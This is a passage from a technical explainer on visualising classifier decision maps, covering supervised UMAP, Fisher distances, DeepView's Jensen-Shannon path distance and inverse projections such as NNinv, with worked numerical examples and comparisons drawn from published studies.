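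Supervised UMAP changes the weights between neighbours instead. As Zhang, Ding and Jin (2026), in *A Comparative Study of UMAP and Other Dimensionality Reduction Methods*, describe it, the algorithm multiplies the weight $v_{j|i}$ by $e^{-f}$ if the two points have different labels, where

$$f = \frac{2.5}{1-\alpha}$$

and the user chooses $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the factor is 0.0067. Two neighbours with one-way weights of 0.37 and 0.5 normally have a merged weight of 0.68, but if their labels differ, it falls to 0.006. At $\alpha = 1$ the connection disappears.

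The effect is easy to see on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. In umap-learn's official guide, *UMAP for Supervised Dimension Reduction and Metric Learning*, an ordinary UMAP plot leaves coats, shirts and pullovers overlapping. Supervised UMAP separates all ten classes, which the guide calls "expected – we gave the algorithm all the class information". When only the training images have labels and the test images are added afterwards without them, some T-shirts end up among the shirts and some pullovers among the coats.

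Neither method uses any model's predictions, so neither plot can reveal a classifier's mistakes. The harbour photographs would keep the same positions whether a classifier labelled them cars or ships.

### Ten projections compared

In a 2015 paper, Schulz and colleagues extended their earlier method for drawing classifiers and tested it with several kinds of classifier and projection. They began with a small artificial dataset in which one class forms a flat disc inside a ring of the other, with one stray point. They trained two support vector machines on it and projected the data with PCA. In the resulting pictures, the more flexible machine has a convoluted boundary that bends to include the stray point. The other has a smooth boundary and misclassifies that point, but should do better on new data.

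Their main comparison covers five projection methods, each with and without the Fisher distance. Besides t-SNE and the self-organising map, they used:

- Isomap, which preserves distances measured through a network of neighbours
- maximum variance unfolding, which spreads the data out as far as it can without changing the distances between neighbours
- generative topographic mapping, a probabilistic relative of the self-organising map

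They applied all ten to random samples of 1,500 points from three data sets.

| Data set | Classes | Numbers per input |
|---|---|---|
| Letter (distorted capitals) | 26 | 16 |
| Phoneme (speech sounds) | 13 | 20 |
| USPS (handwritten digits from the US Postal Service) | 10 | 30 |

The researchers used PCA to reduce the 256 pixels of each USPS image to 30 numbers. The classifiers were again support vector machines, one for each pair of classes, combined by majority vote. The letters required 325 machines.

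They scored each picture by ten-fold cross-validation, fitting the inverse projection on nine parts of the data and measuring round-trip agreement on the tenth. The Fisher version scored higher in all 15 comparisons. The best results came from t-SNE, the self-organising map and generative topographic mapping, each with the Fisher distance. SVMV, an earlier method for drawing support vector machines, used the self-organising map with ordinary distance, so the Fisher distance improved on that too.

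The test favours the Fisher versions. The researchers projected all 1,500 points before dividing them, so only the inverse projection had to handle unseen points. Each test point's class information had already influenced its position. A point the classifier labels 7 therefore lands among others it labels 7, where the background is likely to have the right colour.

The models were also much simpler than the ones people now want to inspect. The paper covers only shallow models (support vector machines, decision trees and a prototype-based classifier), with at most 30 numbers per input. *DeepView* describes the 2015 method as restricted to shallow classifiers and data of low intrinsic dimension, meaning they vary in only a few directions.

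### The ball with a broken tube

An artificial example lets us compare both label sources on the same model. Schulz and colleagues filled a three-dimensional ball evenly with points. One class forms a curved tube through the ball, with a gap partway along, and the other class fills the remaining space, including the gap. The classes also mix in a noisy region. Ordinary t-SNE split the tube into pieces that look almost arbitrary.

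The classifier was robust soft learning vector quantisation (RSLVQ), which represents each class by a few typical points called prototypes and computes its probabilities from them. The researchers gave it only four prototypes per class, too few for this shape, and it classified 90% of the points correctly.

They then drew this classifier twice, using t-SNE with the Fisher distance. With a Parzen estimate from the true labels, the two parts of the tube lie far apart because the true class changes twice across the gap. This picture agrees with the model on 92% of the points. With the classifier's own probabilities, the parts lie close together and agreement is 95%.

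The two parts lie close together because the model's probabilities hardly change across the gap. The classifier assigns the points in the gap to the tube, which explains part of its 10% error. The distances in the true-label picture cannot show this because they represent a gap that the classifier misses.

The difference of three percentage points is weak evidence by itself because it comes from one artificial data set. The two pictures also differ in more than the source of their labels, since one uses a Parzen estimate and the other uses exact probabilities. The prototypes offer a better check because their true positions in the ball are known. In the true-label picture, three of the tube's four prototypes lie on top of one another and a stretch of the tube has none. In the picture based on the classifier's outputs, prototypes of the other class surround the tube's prototypes, and a plot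 of the original three dimensions confirms that arrangement.

### Telling hard data from a weak model

An experiment on the USPS digits isolates the effect of the labels, because it uses the Parzen estimate with both true and predicted labels. Schulz and colleagues trained a decision tree that classified 89% of the training images correctly but only 66% of the test images, then drew it with the Fisher version of the self-organising map. Agreement was 92.3% when the estimate used the tree's predicted labels and 87.8% when it used the true ones.

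Comparing the two pictures helps to tell whether confusion between classes comes from the classifier or the data. In the picture made with the tree's labels, some 8s lie in the region of the 9s, and the 3s and 5s overlap. In the picture made with the true labels, the 8s and 9s are separate and the 3s and 5s hardly overlap, so the digits can be told apart and the confusion comes from the tree. If the classes had overlapped in both pictures, the images themselves might have been ambiguous.

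The researchers also trained an RSLVQ classifier with two prototypes per digit, which classified 97.2% of the training images and 87.3% of the test images correctly. The map agreed with the classifier on 97.9% of the points. A t-SNE picture of the same model showed the two prototypes on top of each other for every digit except 1, 3 and 5, which suggested that most of the second prototypes were unnecessary. To test this, they retrained the model with one prototype per digit, and test accuracy fell only to 86.9%.

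### A faithful picture of a useless model

The hardest case in the 2015 paper is a classifier trained on random labels, which give it nothing to learn. Schulz and colleagues scattered 500 points at random in a cube and labelled them in three ways: by which side of a plane they lay on, by their position relative to two parallel planes, and at random. They mapped the points into ten dimensions with a random matrix, trained a support vector machine on each set of labels, and visualised all three classifiers using t-SNE with the Fisher distance. Besides round-trip agreement, they measured the correlation between the classifier's certainty at each data point and the certainty shown in the picture.

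| Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Round-trip agreement | Correlation of certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plane | 100% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| Two planes | 96.5% | 95.2% | 96.0% | 0.90 |
| Chance | 51.5% | 48.0% | 100% | 0.82 |

The model trained on random labels predicts no better than chance, yet its decision map has the highest agreement of the three. Agreement is calculated without the true labels, so a map can represent a model faithfully even when the model's predictions are wrong.

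The 100% may also have been easy to reach. A classifier that gave almost every point the same class would be right about half the time on random labels, and its visualisation would have almost no boundary that could be misplaced. The correlation of certainty is a harder test in that case, and it was lowest for this model.

In the second row, two parallel planes cut a cube into three slabs, but the researchers count four coherent regions in the picture. The projection seems to have split one slab in two despite 96% agreement, so the shapes it shows may be misleading.

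Colouring the dots by true class and the background by predicted class lets a reader recognise a useless model, because dots of both colours will be scattered over the same zone. If the dots were coloured by predicted class instead, the same model would look successful. DeepView colours the dots by true class and marks each misclassified dot with a cross in the colour of its predicted class.

### Separation by construction

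The random-label experiment concerns the background colours, but the gaps between groups of dots can also mislead. Ruiz-Perez, Guan and colleagues (2020) showed this in *So you think you can PLS-DA?* for partial least squares discriminant analysis, a linear projection popular in biology that finds the directions that covary most with the labels. They generated random points, labelled them at random and varied the ratio of samples to features.

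When there were at least twice as many features as samples, the method found a plane that separated the two meaningless classes perfectly. On points left out of the fitting, its error rates were 0.53, 0.53, 0.50 and 0.48 as the ratio of samples to features went from 2:1 to 1:200, about the same as guessing. Datasets with far more features than samples are common in practice. A genetic study, for example, may have 50 samples and 50,000 genes.

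Rhodes, Wolf and colleagues (2020) make the same complaint in *Supervised Visualization for Data Exploration*, where they say many supervised projections create "over-emphasized separation between class clusters". A Fisher distance estimated from labels can do this too. With a very narrow bandwidth, the Parzen estimate at each example repeats that example's own label, so even random labels produce large distances between the classes. If the probabilities come from the model instead, the groups follow its predictions, so a network that had memorised random labels would also produce neat clusters.

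The argument for using the classifier's own outputs is that the classifier is the object of study. If its probabilities change sharply between two groups of images, the gap between them in the picture reflects that change, whether or not the images differ in a way that matters to people. An ordinary projection would keep more of the data's own structure, including differences the classifier may ignore, such as brightness.

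This defence does not extend to claims about the data. A biologist cannot use a plot to tell whether patients with a disease form a natural group if the plot used the diagnosis to place them. De Bodt and colleagues warn that separating the classes can conflict with preserving the structure of the data when the labels do not correspond to the main structure.

*Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) describes a measure, called precision, that can help answer that question. t-SNE and UMAP compute neighbour weights before they place any points in the plot, and precision is the share of each point's weight that goes to points with the same label. If precision is high for weights computed from ordinary distances, the classes were already separate in the data. The weights have to come from a version of t-SNE or UMAP that ignores the labels, because supervised UMAP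 at $\alpha = 1$ removes every connection between different classes and would score 1 even on random labels.

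## DeepView's distance

The Fisher distance needs gradients, which are slow to compute for a deep network and useless for a decision tree. The final version of *DeepView* (Schulz et al., 2020) avoids gradients by directly comparing the model's outputs at nearby inputs.

### Comparing two outputs

Let $p$ and $q$ be the class probabilities at two inputs, and let $m = (p+q)/2$ be their average. The Jensen-Shannon distance is

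$$d_{JS}(p,q) = \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)}.$$

Unlike the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the Jensen-Shannon distance does not depend on the order of the two outputs. It also stays finite when one output gives a class zero probability, because the average $m$ is zero only where both outputs are. Its maximum is $\sqrt{\ln 2}$, about 0.83, which occurs when no class has nonzero probability in both outputs.

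For the outputs (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99), the average is (0.5, 0.5), both divergences are 0.637 and the distance is 0.80. Going through (0.5, 0.5) takes two steps of 0.44 that total 0.88, so the detour is longer than the direct route, as it should be. Without the square root, the direct route would be 0.64 and the detour only 0.39.

### Two defects and their repairs

Schulz and colleagues reject the simplest use of this formula, which defines the distance between inputs $x$ and $y$ as $d_{JS}(p(x), p(y))$, because it collapses all inputs with the same output to a single point. The turtle shells of 130 by 100 and 140 by 90 millimetres would be indistinguishable, as would any two photographs that a network classifies as ships with the same probabilities. Separate pieces of a decision zone would also merge, as explained earlier.

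DeepView adds a share of the ordinary distance between the inputs to prevent the collapse. It also sums the changes in the output along a path, as the Fisher distance does, to keep separate pieces of a zone apart. Both are needed. The summed change between the two turtle shells is zero, so only the input distance can separate them. Adding only the input distance would separate two groups of ships by how different they look, but would not account for the cars in between.

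### The definition

Write $d_S$ for the ordinary distance between inputs, usually straight-line distance, and $\lambda$ for the mixing weight, a number from 0 to 1. Let $\gamma$ be a path that starts at $x$ when $t=0$ and ends at $y$ when $t=1$. Cutting it at the times $0=t_0<t_1<\dots<t_n=1$ gives $n$ pieces, and the length of the path is

$$L(\gamma) = \sup \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(1-\lambda)\,d_{JS}\big(p(\gamma(t_{i-1})),\,p(\gamma(t_i))\big) + \lambda\, d_S\big(\gamma(t_{i-1}),\,\gamma(t_i)\big)\Big].$$

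The supremum is over all ways of cutting the path. Because both distances satisfy the triangle inequality, an extra cut can only increase the sum or leave it unchanged, so the length is the value that the sum approaches as the pieces get shorter. DeepView's distance is the length of the shortest path:

$$d(x,y) = \inf_{\gamma} L(\gamma).$$

This is Definition 1 of the paper. When $\lambda$ is above 0, every path between two different inputs has a positive length, so inputs no longer collapse.

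Suppose a logistic model's output changes from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.01, 0.99) along a path, and set $\lambda$ to 0 so that only the classifier counts. If the score $z$ changes by the same amount on every piece, the sum grows as follows:

| Number of pieces | Sum of Jensen-Shannon distances |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.95 |
| No limit | 0.97 |

A path that enters the other class and comes back is about 1.94 long, although the direct distance between its ends is 0. Schulz and colleagues illustrate this effect with a two-dimensional toy classifier, where a path between two points in the same piece of a zone has length 0.06 and a path to a separate piece of that zone has length 1.01.

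### How it relates to the Fisher distance

Theorem 1 states that for a smooth classifier and $\lambda = 0$,

$$d_{\text{Fisher}}(x,y) = \sqrt8\; d(x,y).$$

The proof rests on what happens over one very short step. Let the class probabilities change from $p_c$ to $p_c + dp_c$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence for a small change is half the sum of $dp_c^2/p_c$. The average $m$ lies halfway between the two outputs, so each divergence in the Jensen-Shannon formula covers a change of only $dp_c/2$:

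$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) \approx \frac12\sum_c\frac{(dp_c/2)^2}{p_c} = \frac18\sum_c\frac{dp_c^2}{p_c}.$$

The other divergence has the same value to this order, and so does their average. The Fisher length of the step is $\sqrt{\sum_c dp_c^2/p_c}$, so the Jensen-Shannon distance is the Fisher length divided by $\sqrt8$. This factor is the same for every step, so the same path is shortest under both measures. In the example, 0.97 times $\sqrt8$ is 2.74, the Fisher distance between probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99.

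Schulz and colleagues take this result from physics. In *Measuring thermodynamic length*, Crooks (2007) wanted to measure the distance between equilibrium states of a physical system, which determines the least energy that can be wasted in a slow change between them. Crooks shows that this distance is $\sqrt8$ times the sum of the Jensen-Shannon distances over pieces of the path, and recommends shortening the pieces until the sum stops changing. Any sum over finitely many pieces is a lower bound on the length of the path.

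### Why no gradients are needed

Computing the Fisher matrix requires a backward pass through the network for each class. The Jensen-Shannon distance requires only the class probabilities at both ends of a step, which take one forward pass per input. The software that Schulz and colleagues released therefore works without access to the model's internals. Users provide a single function that returns class probabilities for a batch of inputs.

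Comparing both ends also makes long steps less risky. For two turtles with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.999, the Fisher matrix at the starting point gave a distance of 0.44 instead of the correct 3.02. One Jensen-Shannon step between the same turtles, multiplied by $\sqrt8$, gives 2.34, which is still too short but reflects the change in prediction.

The definition also covers classifiers whose output jumps. If a decision tree gives the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) in one box and (0.2, 0.8) in the next, crossing the edge adds 0.52 at $\lambda=0$, and moving within a box adds nothing. Theorem 1 does not apply here, since the tree has no Fisher distance to compare with. *Targeted Visualization of the Backbone of Encoder LLMs* (Roberts, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) relies on this to draw a classifier that assigns an input's class by a vote of its five nearest neighbours. The vote shares change only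 in jumps, so their gradients would be useless for measuring distance.

### The straight-line approximation

Searching through all paths in a space of 3,072 dimensions is impossible, so DeepView uses the straight line. It places equally spaced points on the line,

$$u_i = \left(1-\frac in\right)x + \frac in\,y, \qquad i = 0, 1, \dots, n,$$

and computes

$$d(x,y) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(1-\lambda)\,d_{JS}\big(p(u_{i-1}),\,p(u_i)\big) + \lambda\,d_S(u_{i-1},u_i)\Big].$$

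When $d_S$ is straight-line distance, the input parts add up to $\lambda$ times the distance between $x$ and $y$ for any number of pieces, so only the part that depends on the classifier is approximate. The software uses five pieces by default.

Schulz and colleagues justify the approximation by citing tests by Peltonen and colleagues, in which visualisations based on straight-line distances scored almost as well as those based on shortest paths. Peltonen and colleagues also varied the number of pieces each line was divided into on the terrain and Phoneme data, and found that Sammon's mapping gained little beyond five. But those inputs had 36 and 20 dimensions, and the class probabilities came from a smooth estimate. A deep network for photographs has about a hundred times as many input dimensions and can have much sharper boundaries.

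Too few pieces make the distance too short. If a sharp boundary lies entirely between two neighbouring points on the line, the crossing adds at most 0.83, while its true length can be as high as 1.11. The error is larger when the points miss a whole zone of another class. With five pieces, the model runs at only four points between the two images, so a randomly placed zone covering 5% of the line falls between points nearly four times out of five. The sum is then close to 0 instead of 1.94.

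The points on the line are also unlike anything in the training data, because they are blends of two photographs. The network still returns probabilities for them, and these count as much towards the distance as its probabilities for real photographs.

Finally, the straight line may not be the shortest path, in which case the distance is too long. Three experiments indicate roughly how often this matters for two images of the same class.

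*Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) examines the lines between all pairs of correctly classified ship images in a test set. The model predicts "ship" all the way along 89% of these lines. Routes made of several such lines connect the remaining pairs, and even the worst-connected image is joined directly to 220 others by lines along which the model predicts only "ship".

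Gu and Borovykh (2023), in *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks*, tested 25 pairs of CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet50 network. For 19 pairs, the straight line between the two images stayed in their class. For the other six, they bent the line step by step towards inputs that the model assigned to the right class. In all six cases, the path stayed in the class after very few steps.

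In *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues studied networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Random points on the straight line between two images with the same predicted class stayed in that class about 80% of the time, so at most about 80% of these lines stay inside the class's zone all the way. One line passed through four other zones. To find a path that stays inside, they took the midpoint of the line, changed it as little as possible to restore the class, and repeated this on both halves. They found such a path for all 1,000 pairs of photographs they tried, usually close to the straight line.

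If the line between two ships passes through the car zone, DeepView's approximation lengthens the distance between them by up to about two units, even though a slightly bent path might avoid that zone. Two separate clusters of ships in a DeepView picture may therefore mean only that the model classifies blends of images from the two clusters as something else, not that the ship zone has two pieces.

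Exact shortest paths would not necessarily give better pictures. If every class forms one connected zone and the model is confident throughout it, the exact distance at $\lambda=0$ between any two images confidently classified as ships is close to zero, and each class shrinks to a dot. The experiments don't establish that these conditions hold, because a path can stay inside a zone while the model's confidence drops. Still, some of the structure visible within a class may exist only because DeepView does not search for a shorter path.

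The input distance discourages long detours, which Schulz and colleagues mention as one of its benefits, but it would not rule out the bends found in these experiments. At $\lambda=0.65$, avoiding a trip into another class and back takes 0.35 × 1.94, or 0.68, off the weighted length of the path. The detour is therefore shorter overall if it adds less than 1.04 to the path's input length, which is a large margin if two typical images are one unit apart.

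### Computing cost

The number of distances grows with the square of the number of images. The paper's largest picture shows 600 images from Fashion-MNIST, which make 600 × 599 / 2 = 179,700 pairs. With five pieces, each pair has four blends between its two images, so the model runs on 718,800 blends and the 600 images themselves.

Schulz and colleagues report that computing the distances took around 90 seconds on a standard desktop computer with a consumer graphics card. If they used five pieces, the model processed about 8,000 inputs per second, which is plausible for a network with only four layers that takes small greyscale images. Colouring the background takes far less work, since the software's default resolution of 100 by 100 needs only 10,000 runs of the model.

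The 10,000 test images of Fashion-MNIST make about 50 million pairs, which would take seven hours to compare at the same speed. A larger network would take longer, in proportion to its processing time per input. UMAP uses only each point's nearest neighbours, and it normally finds them with an approximate search that skips most pairs. Schulz and colleagues say such a search could in principle work for DeepView too.

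Searching for shorter routes through other images, as Peltonen and colleagues did, would add little computation for 600 images. The search reuses the straight-line distances, so the model does not have to run again, and a standard algorithm needs about 600³ = 216 million simple operations. The routes could help with pairs like the 11% of ships whose direct line leaves the zone. But with a large mixing weight, a detour through a third image may add more input distance than it saves.

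### Choosing the mixing weight

A small $\lambda$ produces tight groups of images that the model classifies similarly, and a large one keeps more of the differences between the images themselves. To choose a value, Schulz and colleagues made plots with $\lambda$ between 0.2 and 0.8 and measured how well each dot's five nearest neighbours predicted the model's output for that dot. They chose the largest $\lambda$ that did not make this score significantly worse, which was 0.65 for both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST.

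They have to take the largest value because the score does not penalise values that are too small. If every class shrank to a dot, each dot's neighbours would predict its class perfectly. The software's guide warns that too small a $\lambda$ can produce "collapsed clusters" that represent nothing about the structure of the data.

Roberts and colleagues give examples from both ends of the scale for text. They used BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and trained classifiers on these numbers for tasks such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. In one version, they trained only the classifier and left BERT unchanged. In another, they also trained BERT on the task, which is known as fine-tuning. For each task, they drew 250 sentences not used for training. The table gives the average percentage of dots whose neighbours predicted the wrong answer.

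| Model | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT unchanged | 27 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| BERT fine-tuned | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

For unchanged BERT, a 20% share of the classifier distance was enough to bring out the classes. Fine-tuning had already arranged the sentences by class, so the ordinary distance worked nearly as well on its own. Roberts and colleagues therefore chose $\lambda = 0.8$ for the unchanged model and $\lambda = 1$ for the fine-tuned one. At $\lambda = 0$ the score was just as good, but their example lost most of the variation within each class.

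These values do not carry over to other data sets, because the effect of $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the input distance. The two turtle shells of 130 by 100 mm and 140 by 90 mm are 14.1 apart in millimetres and 0.0141 apart in metres. At $\lambda=0.65$, their input distance contributes 9.2 to DeepView's distance in millimetres and 0.009 in metres. Crossing the boundary from a probability of 0.99 to 0.01 contributes 0.34 in either unit. Switching from millimetres to metres at the same $\lambda$ therefore changes the picture from one that mainly reflects the shells' sizes to one that mainly reflects the classifier's predictions.

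The Jensen-Shannon part of the sum also has an upper limit, while the input distance has none. Each Jensen-Shannon step adds at most 0.83 before weighting, so five steps add at most 4.2. Images have the same problem as the turtles, because some programs store pixel values from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 255. A $\lambda$ of 0.65 on the smaller scale corresponds to 0.007 on the larger one.

The published formula has no scaling factor. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the brightness change of 0.1 described earlier would move a CIFAR-10 image 5.5 units and add 3.6 to its distance, ten times as much as crossing the boundary adds. But the CIFAR-10 picture groups images by the model's predictions, which suggests that the computation put the two parts of the distance on similar scales. An implementation based on the formula alone would need to do the same, for example by dividing all input distances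 by their average.

The 2019 preprint also omits the factor $1-\lambda$ from the classifier distance before adding $\lambda$ times the input distance, so the same value of $\lambda$ gives a different mixture there.

Roberts and colleagues measured the distance between inputs with cosine distance instead of straight-line distance. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, and is common for text. It does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so it falls outside Definition 1. Two lists of equal length at an angle of 60 degrees have a cosine distance of 0.5. Applying the formula as printed gives a sum of 0.11 over five pieces and 0.01 over fifty, so with this distance, using more pieces also reduces the influence of the inputs.

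### Fisher UMAP

After computing a distance for every pair, DeepView gives the table to UMAP in place of ordinary distances. Schulz and colleagues call the combination Fisher UMAP. They keep UMAP's formula for the weight of a neighbour but square both distances in it.

A small example shows how the new distance changes the neighbours. Suppose an image of a ship has three neighbours, with input distances scaled so that typical images are one unit apart. One neighbour is a car that looks similar. The other two are ships, one of which lies beyond a zone of cars. With $\lambda=0.65$ and UMAP's scale $\sigma_i$ set to 0.5, the weights are:

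| Neighbour | Input distance | Summed change in output | Combined distance | Weight, input only | Weight, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Ship in the same region | 1.0 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Ship beyond the cars | 1.0 | 1.94 | 1.33 | 0.49 | 0.07 |

With ordinary distance, the car is the closest neighbour and the two ships are equally far away. The combined distance makes the ship in the same region the closest neighbour and almost disconnects the ship beyond the cars.

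UMAP adapts $\sigma_i$ to the distances around each point, so multiplying all the distances by a constant does not change the weights. The factor $\sqrt8$ in Theorem 1 therefore makes no difference to a picture drawn with $\lambda=0$. For other values of $\lambda$, only the relative size of the distance's two parts matters.

Schulz and colleagues set the number of neighbours to 30 for all their pictures. Their CIFAR-10 picture shows 300 random test images from ten classes, about 30 per class. An image's neighbours can therefore be almost all from its own class, which leaves few links between classes to determine the clusters' relative positions.

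## Colouring the space between the data points

Fisher UMAP assigns positions only to the data points. DeepView's CIFAR-10 picture has 300 dots, but the software's default grid has 10,000 positions, so at least 9,700 of them have no image for the classifier to label. An inverse projection has to supply the missing images.

### Many inputs for one position

The turtle classifier shows why this task has no unique answer. Suppose the projection keeps only the length of each shell, so the picture has a single axis. Every shell that is 130 millimetres long is then plotted at position 130. The classifier predicts male if such a shell is 80 millimetres wide and female if it is 100 millimetres wide. The colour at that position therefore depends on which shell the inverse projection returns.

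A projection that preserves the directions affecting the classifier's prediction reduces this problem. If the axis showed length plus width, all the shells at one position would have the same class probabilities, so any of them would give the right colour. With ten classes, however, two axes cannot preserve every such direction.

t-SNE has no formula for the position of a new input, so there may be no mapping to invert between the plotted points. Wang and Telea point out in *Investigating Desirable Properties of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps* that a projection only has to place a finite set of points, while an inverse projection has to return an input for every position in the plane.

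Wang and colleagues show the ambiguity in *LCIP*. Their inverse projection takes a position and 16 extra numbers that hold information the projection lost. When they moved these numbers towards those of a slanted 0, the digits at other positions slanted too. In a three-dimensional example with six classes, changing the extra numbers also changed the decision map, although the dots and the classifier stayed the same.

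### The 2015 kernel

The 2015 method of Schulz and colleagues interpolates between data points. It assigns to a position $y$ the input

$$P^{-1}(y) = \frac{\sum_j \beta_j\,k_j(y)}{\sum_j k_j(y)}, \qquad k_j(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert y-y_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma_j^2}\right),$$

where the $y_j$ are a random subset of the dots. This is a weighted average, like the Parzen estimate, but the weights depend on distances in the picture. The $\beta_j$ are points in the input space, which the method adjusts step by step to minimise

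$$E = \sum_i \left(x_i-P^{-1}(y_i)\right)^\top J(x_i)\left(x_i-P^{-1}(y_i)\right).$$

When the Fisher information matrix $J$ weights the squared error, differences that do not affect the class probabilities add nothing to it. Suppose the data point is a shell of 130 by 100 millimetres. Returning 140 by 90 gives an ordinary squared error of 200, while returning 130 by 90 gives 100. But the first shell has the same probability of being female as the original, 0.73, while the second lies exactly on the decision boundary. Their Fisher-weighted errors are 0 and 0.20, so minimising the weighted error favours the first.

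The weighting also gives too little weight to some errors that matter. At a shell with a probability of 0.999, the matrix is almost zero. If the reconstructed shell's length and width add up to 100 millimetres less than the original's, the weighted error is only 0.10, even though the prediction changes to male. The approximation is accurate close to the data points, and Schulz and colleagues rely on the reconstructions getting that close during fitting.

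### DeepView's weighted average

To add a new input to a finished picture, UMAP computes the input's neighbour weights and looks for the position that matches them best. DeepView reverses the procedure: it starts from a position $y$ and looks for the input $x$ whose weights match best. The weights in the picture and in the input space are

$$w_i(y) = \frac{1}{1+a\,\lVert y_i-y\rVert^{2b}}, \qquad v_i(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert\theta_i-x\rVert^2}{\sigma_i}\right).$$

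Each $\theta_i$ is a reference point in the input space, one for each dot. The cost is UMAP's cross-entropy with $v$ and $w$ exchanged. Without the terms that do not depend on $x$, it is

$$\sum_i \frac{w_i(y)\,\lVert\theta_i-x\rVert^2}{\sigma_i} \;-\; \sum_i \left(1-w_i(y)\right)\log\left(1-v_i(x)\right).$$

The first sum pulls $x$ towards reference points whose dots are near $y$, and the second pushes it away from the others. According to Theorem 2 of the paper, the second sum has little effect in high dimensions. If the inputs contain Gaussian noise, the average size of the second sum shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-D/2}$, where $D$ is the number of dimensions. Noise in every dimension adds to the squared distance, so $x$ is far from all the reference points and every $v_i(x)$ is close to zero.

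The proof requires a noise variance of at least $0.86\,\sigma_i$ per dimension. This is a strong assumption, because for a CIFAR-10 image it implies squared distances of about $2{,}600\,\sigma_i$. The approximation works at much smaller distances, since $v_i$ is already below 0.0001 at a squared distance of $10\,\sigma_i$.

Setting the derivative of the first sum to zero gives the formula that DeepView uses:

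$$P^{-1}(y) = \frac{\sum_i \left(w_i(y)/\sigma_i\right)\theta_i}{\sum_j w_j(y)/\sigma_j}.$$

Measuring the distances with a fixed Fisher matrix would give the same average. Schulz and colleagues also tried fitting the inverse projection with Fisher matrices and got results comparable to those with ordinary distance, so the 2015 method's forgiving error measure may not be essential.

### One pixel worked out

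In this example, three dots lie at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 3), the turtle shells below are their reference points, and $a$, $b$ and every $\sigma_i$ equal 1. The pixel is at (1, 0).

| Reference point (mm) | Squared distance from pixel | Weight | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 by 100 | 1 | 0.50 | 45.8% |
| 115 by 90 | 1 | 0.50 | 45.8% |
| 150 by 120 | 10 | 0.09 | 8.3% |

The average is a shell of 124.8 by 97.1 millimetres. The classifier gives it a 0.55 probability of being female, so the pixel gets a pale version of the female colour.

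The third dot changes the result, although it is more than three times as far from the pixel as the other two. Without it, the average would be 122.5 by 95, which the classifier labels male. The pixel is also labelled male under the 2015 formula with the same reference points and a bandwidth of 1, because the weights fall off faster and the third shell's share is only 0.6%. The colour of a pixel near a boundary can therefore depend on the choice of inverse projection, even when the dots and the classifier are the same.

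The reference points have to differ from the data points. At the second dot, the formula returns a shell of 119.3 by 93.3, because the other two reference points also contribute. For the formula to return a data point of 115 by 90 there, its reference point has to be smaller. DeepView finds the reference points by solving linear equations, one per data point for each input number. For photographs, the solution can include pixel values outside the valid range, so a reference point need not be a real image.

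The constant $a$ controls how much the inputs blend. A small value spreads the weight over many dots and makes the background smoother. Schulz and colleagues set $b$ to 1 and chose the smallest $a$ that did not cause many wrong colours at the data points.

Far from all the dots, the weights $w_i$ become nearly equal, so the formula returns almost the same input everywhere in that region. This input is an average of all the reference points, in which those with a small $\sigma_i$ count for more. A large, evenly coloured margin around a DeepView picture may therefore show only how the model classifies this average.

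### A neural network as the inverse

*Deep Learning Inverse Multidimensional Projections* (Espadoto, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2019) replaces the formula with a neural network, later named NNinv. The network takes the two coordinates of a position and outputs one number for each dimension of the data. It has four hidden layers of 2,048 units each, or about 14 million weights in total when the data are greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the mean squared difference between each data point and the network's output at that point's position.

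The method works with any projection because it needs only the data and their positions. It is fast enough for interactive use. For 40,000 positions or more, it was about ten times as fast as an earlier method based on radial basis functions (RBF) and nearly a hundred times as fast as iLAMP, which combines nearby data points.

In *UnProjection*, a longer study of the method, Espadoto, Appleby and colleagues (2021) found that the reconstructed images were blurrier than the originals, probably because different images have almost the same position. The network can return only one output there, and a blend of the images gives a smaller total error than a sharp copy of any one of them. So NNinv can produce blends too, although its formula contains no explicit average.

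The 2019 paper also shows how much the inverse projection affects a picture. Espadoto and colleagues used different inverse projections to colour the same projections of MNIST for the same network, which classified 99.6% of its training images correctly. RBF broke the zones into scattered fragments and produced "false islands" of colour with hardly any dots of that class. NNinv and iLAMP gave smoother, more connected zones.

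The researchers preferred these smoother maps because earlier work found that the zones of such networks are connected and have fairly smooth boundaries. This finding is reasonable evidence against the RBF maps, but it also favours any inverse projection that smooths the map, including one that hides a real island.

### What a blend can show

All these methods construct the missing inputs by blending data points, so the background shows how the network classifies those blends. The average of two turtle shells is a possible turtle shell, but the average of two photographs is a double exposure, which may be unlike anything the network was trained on. The network still divides its probability among the known classes, so the pixel is coloured in the same way as the others.

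Wang and colleagues looked at the images generated for such pixels. On Fashion-MNIST, iLAMP and RBF mixed high heels with boots, and RBF also mixed shoes with trousers. NNinv avoided these mixtures but produced jagged or ambiguous shapes. Along a line from a 9 to an 8 in a plot of MNIST, all three produced some shapes that did not look like any digit. Wang and colleagues' own method gave more recognisable images in these tests.

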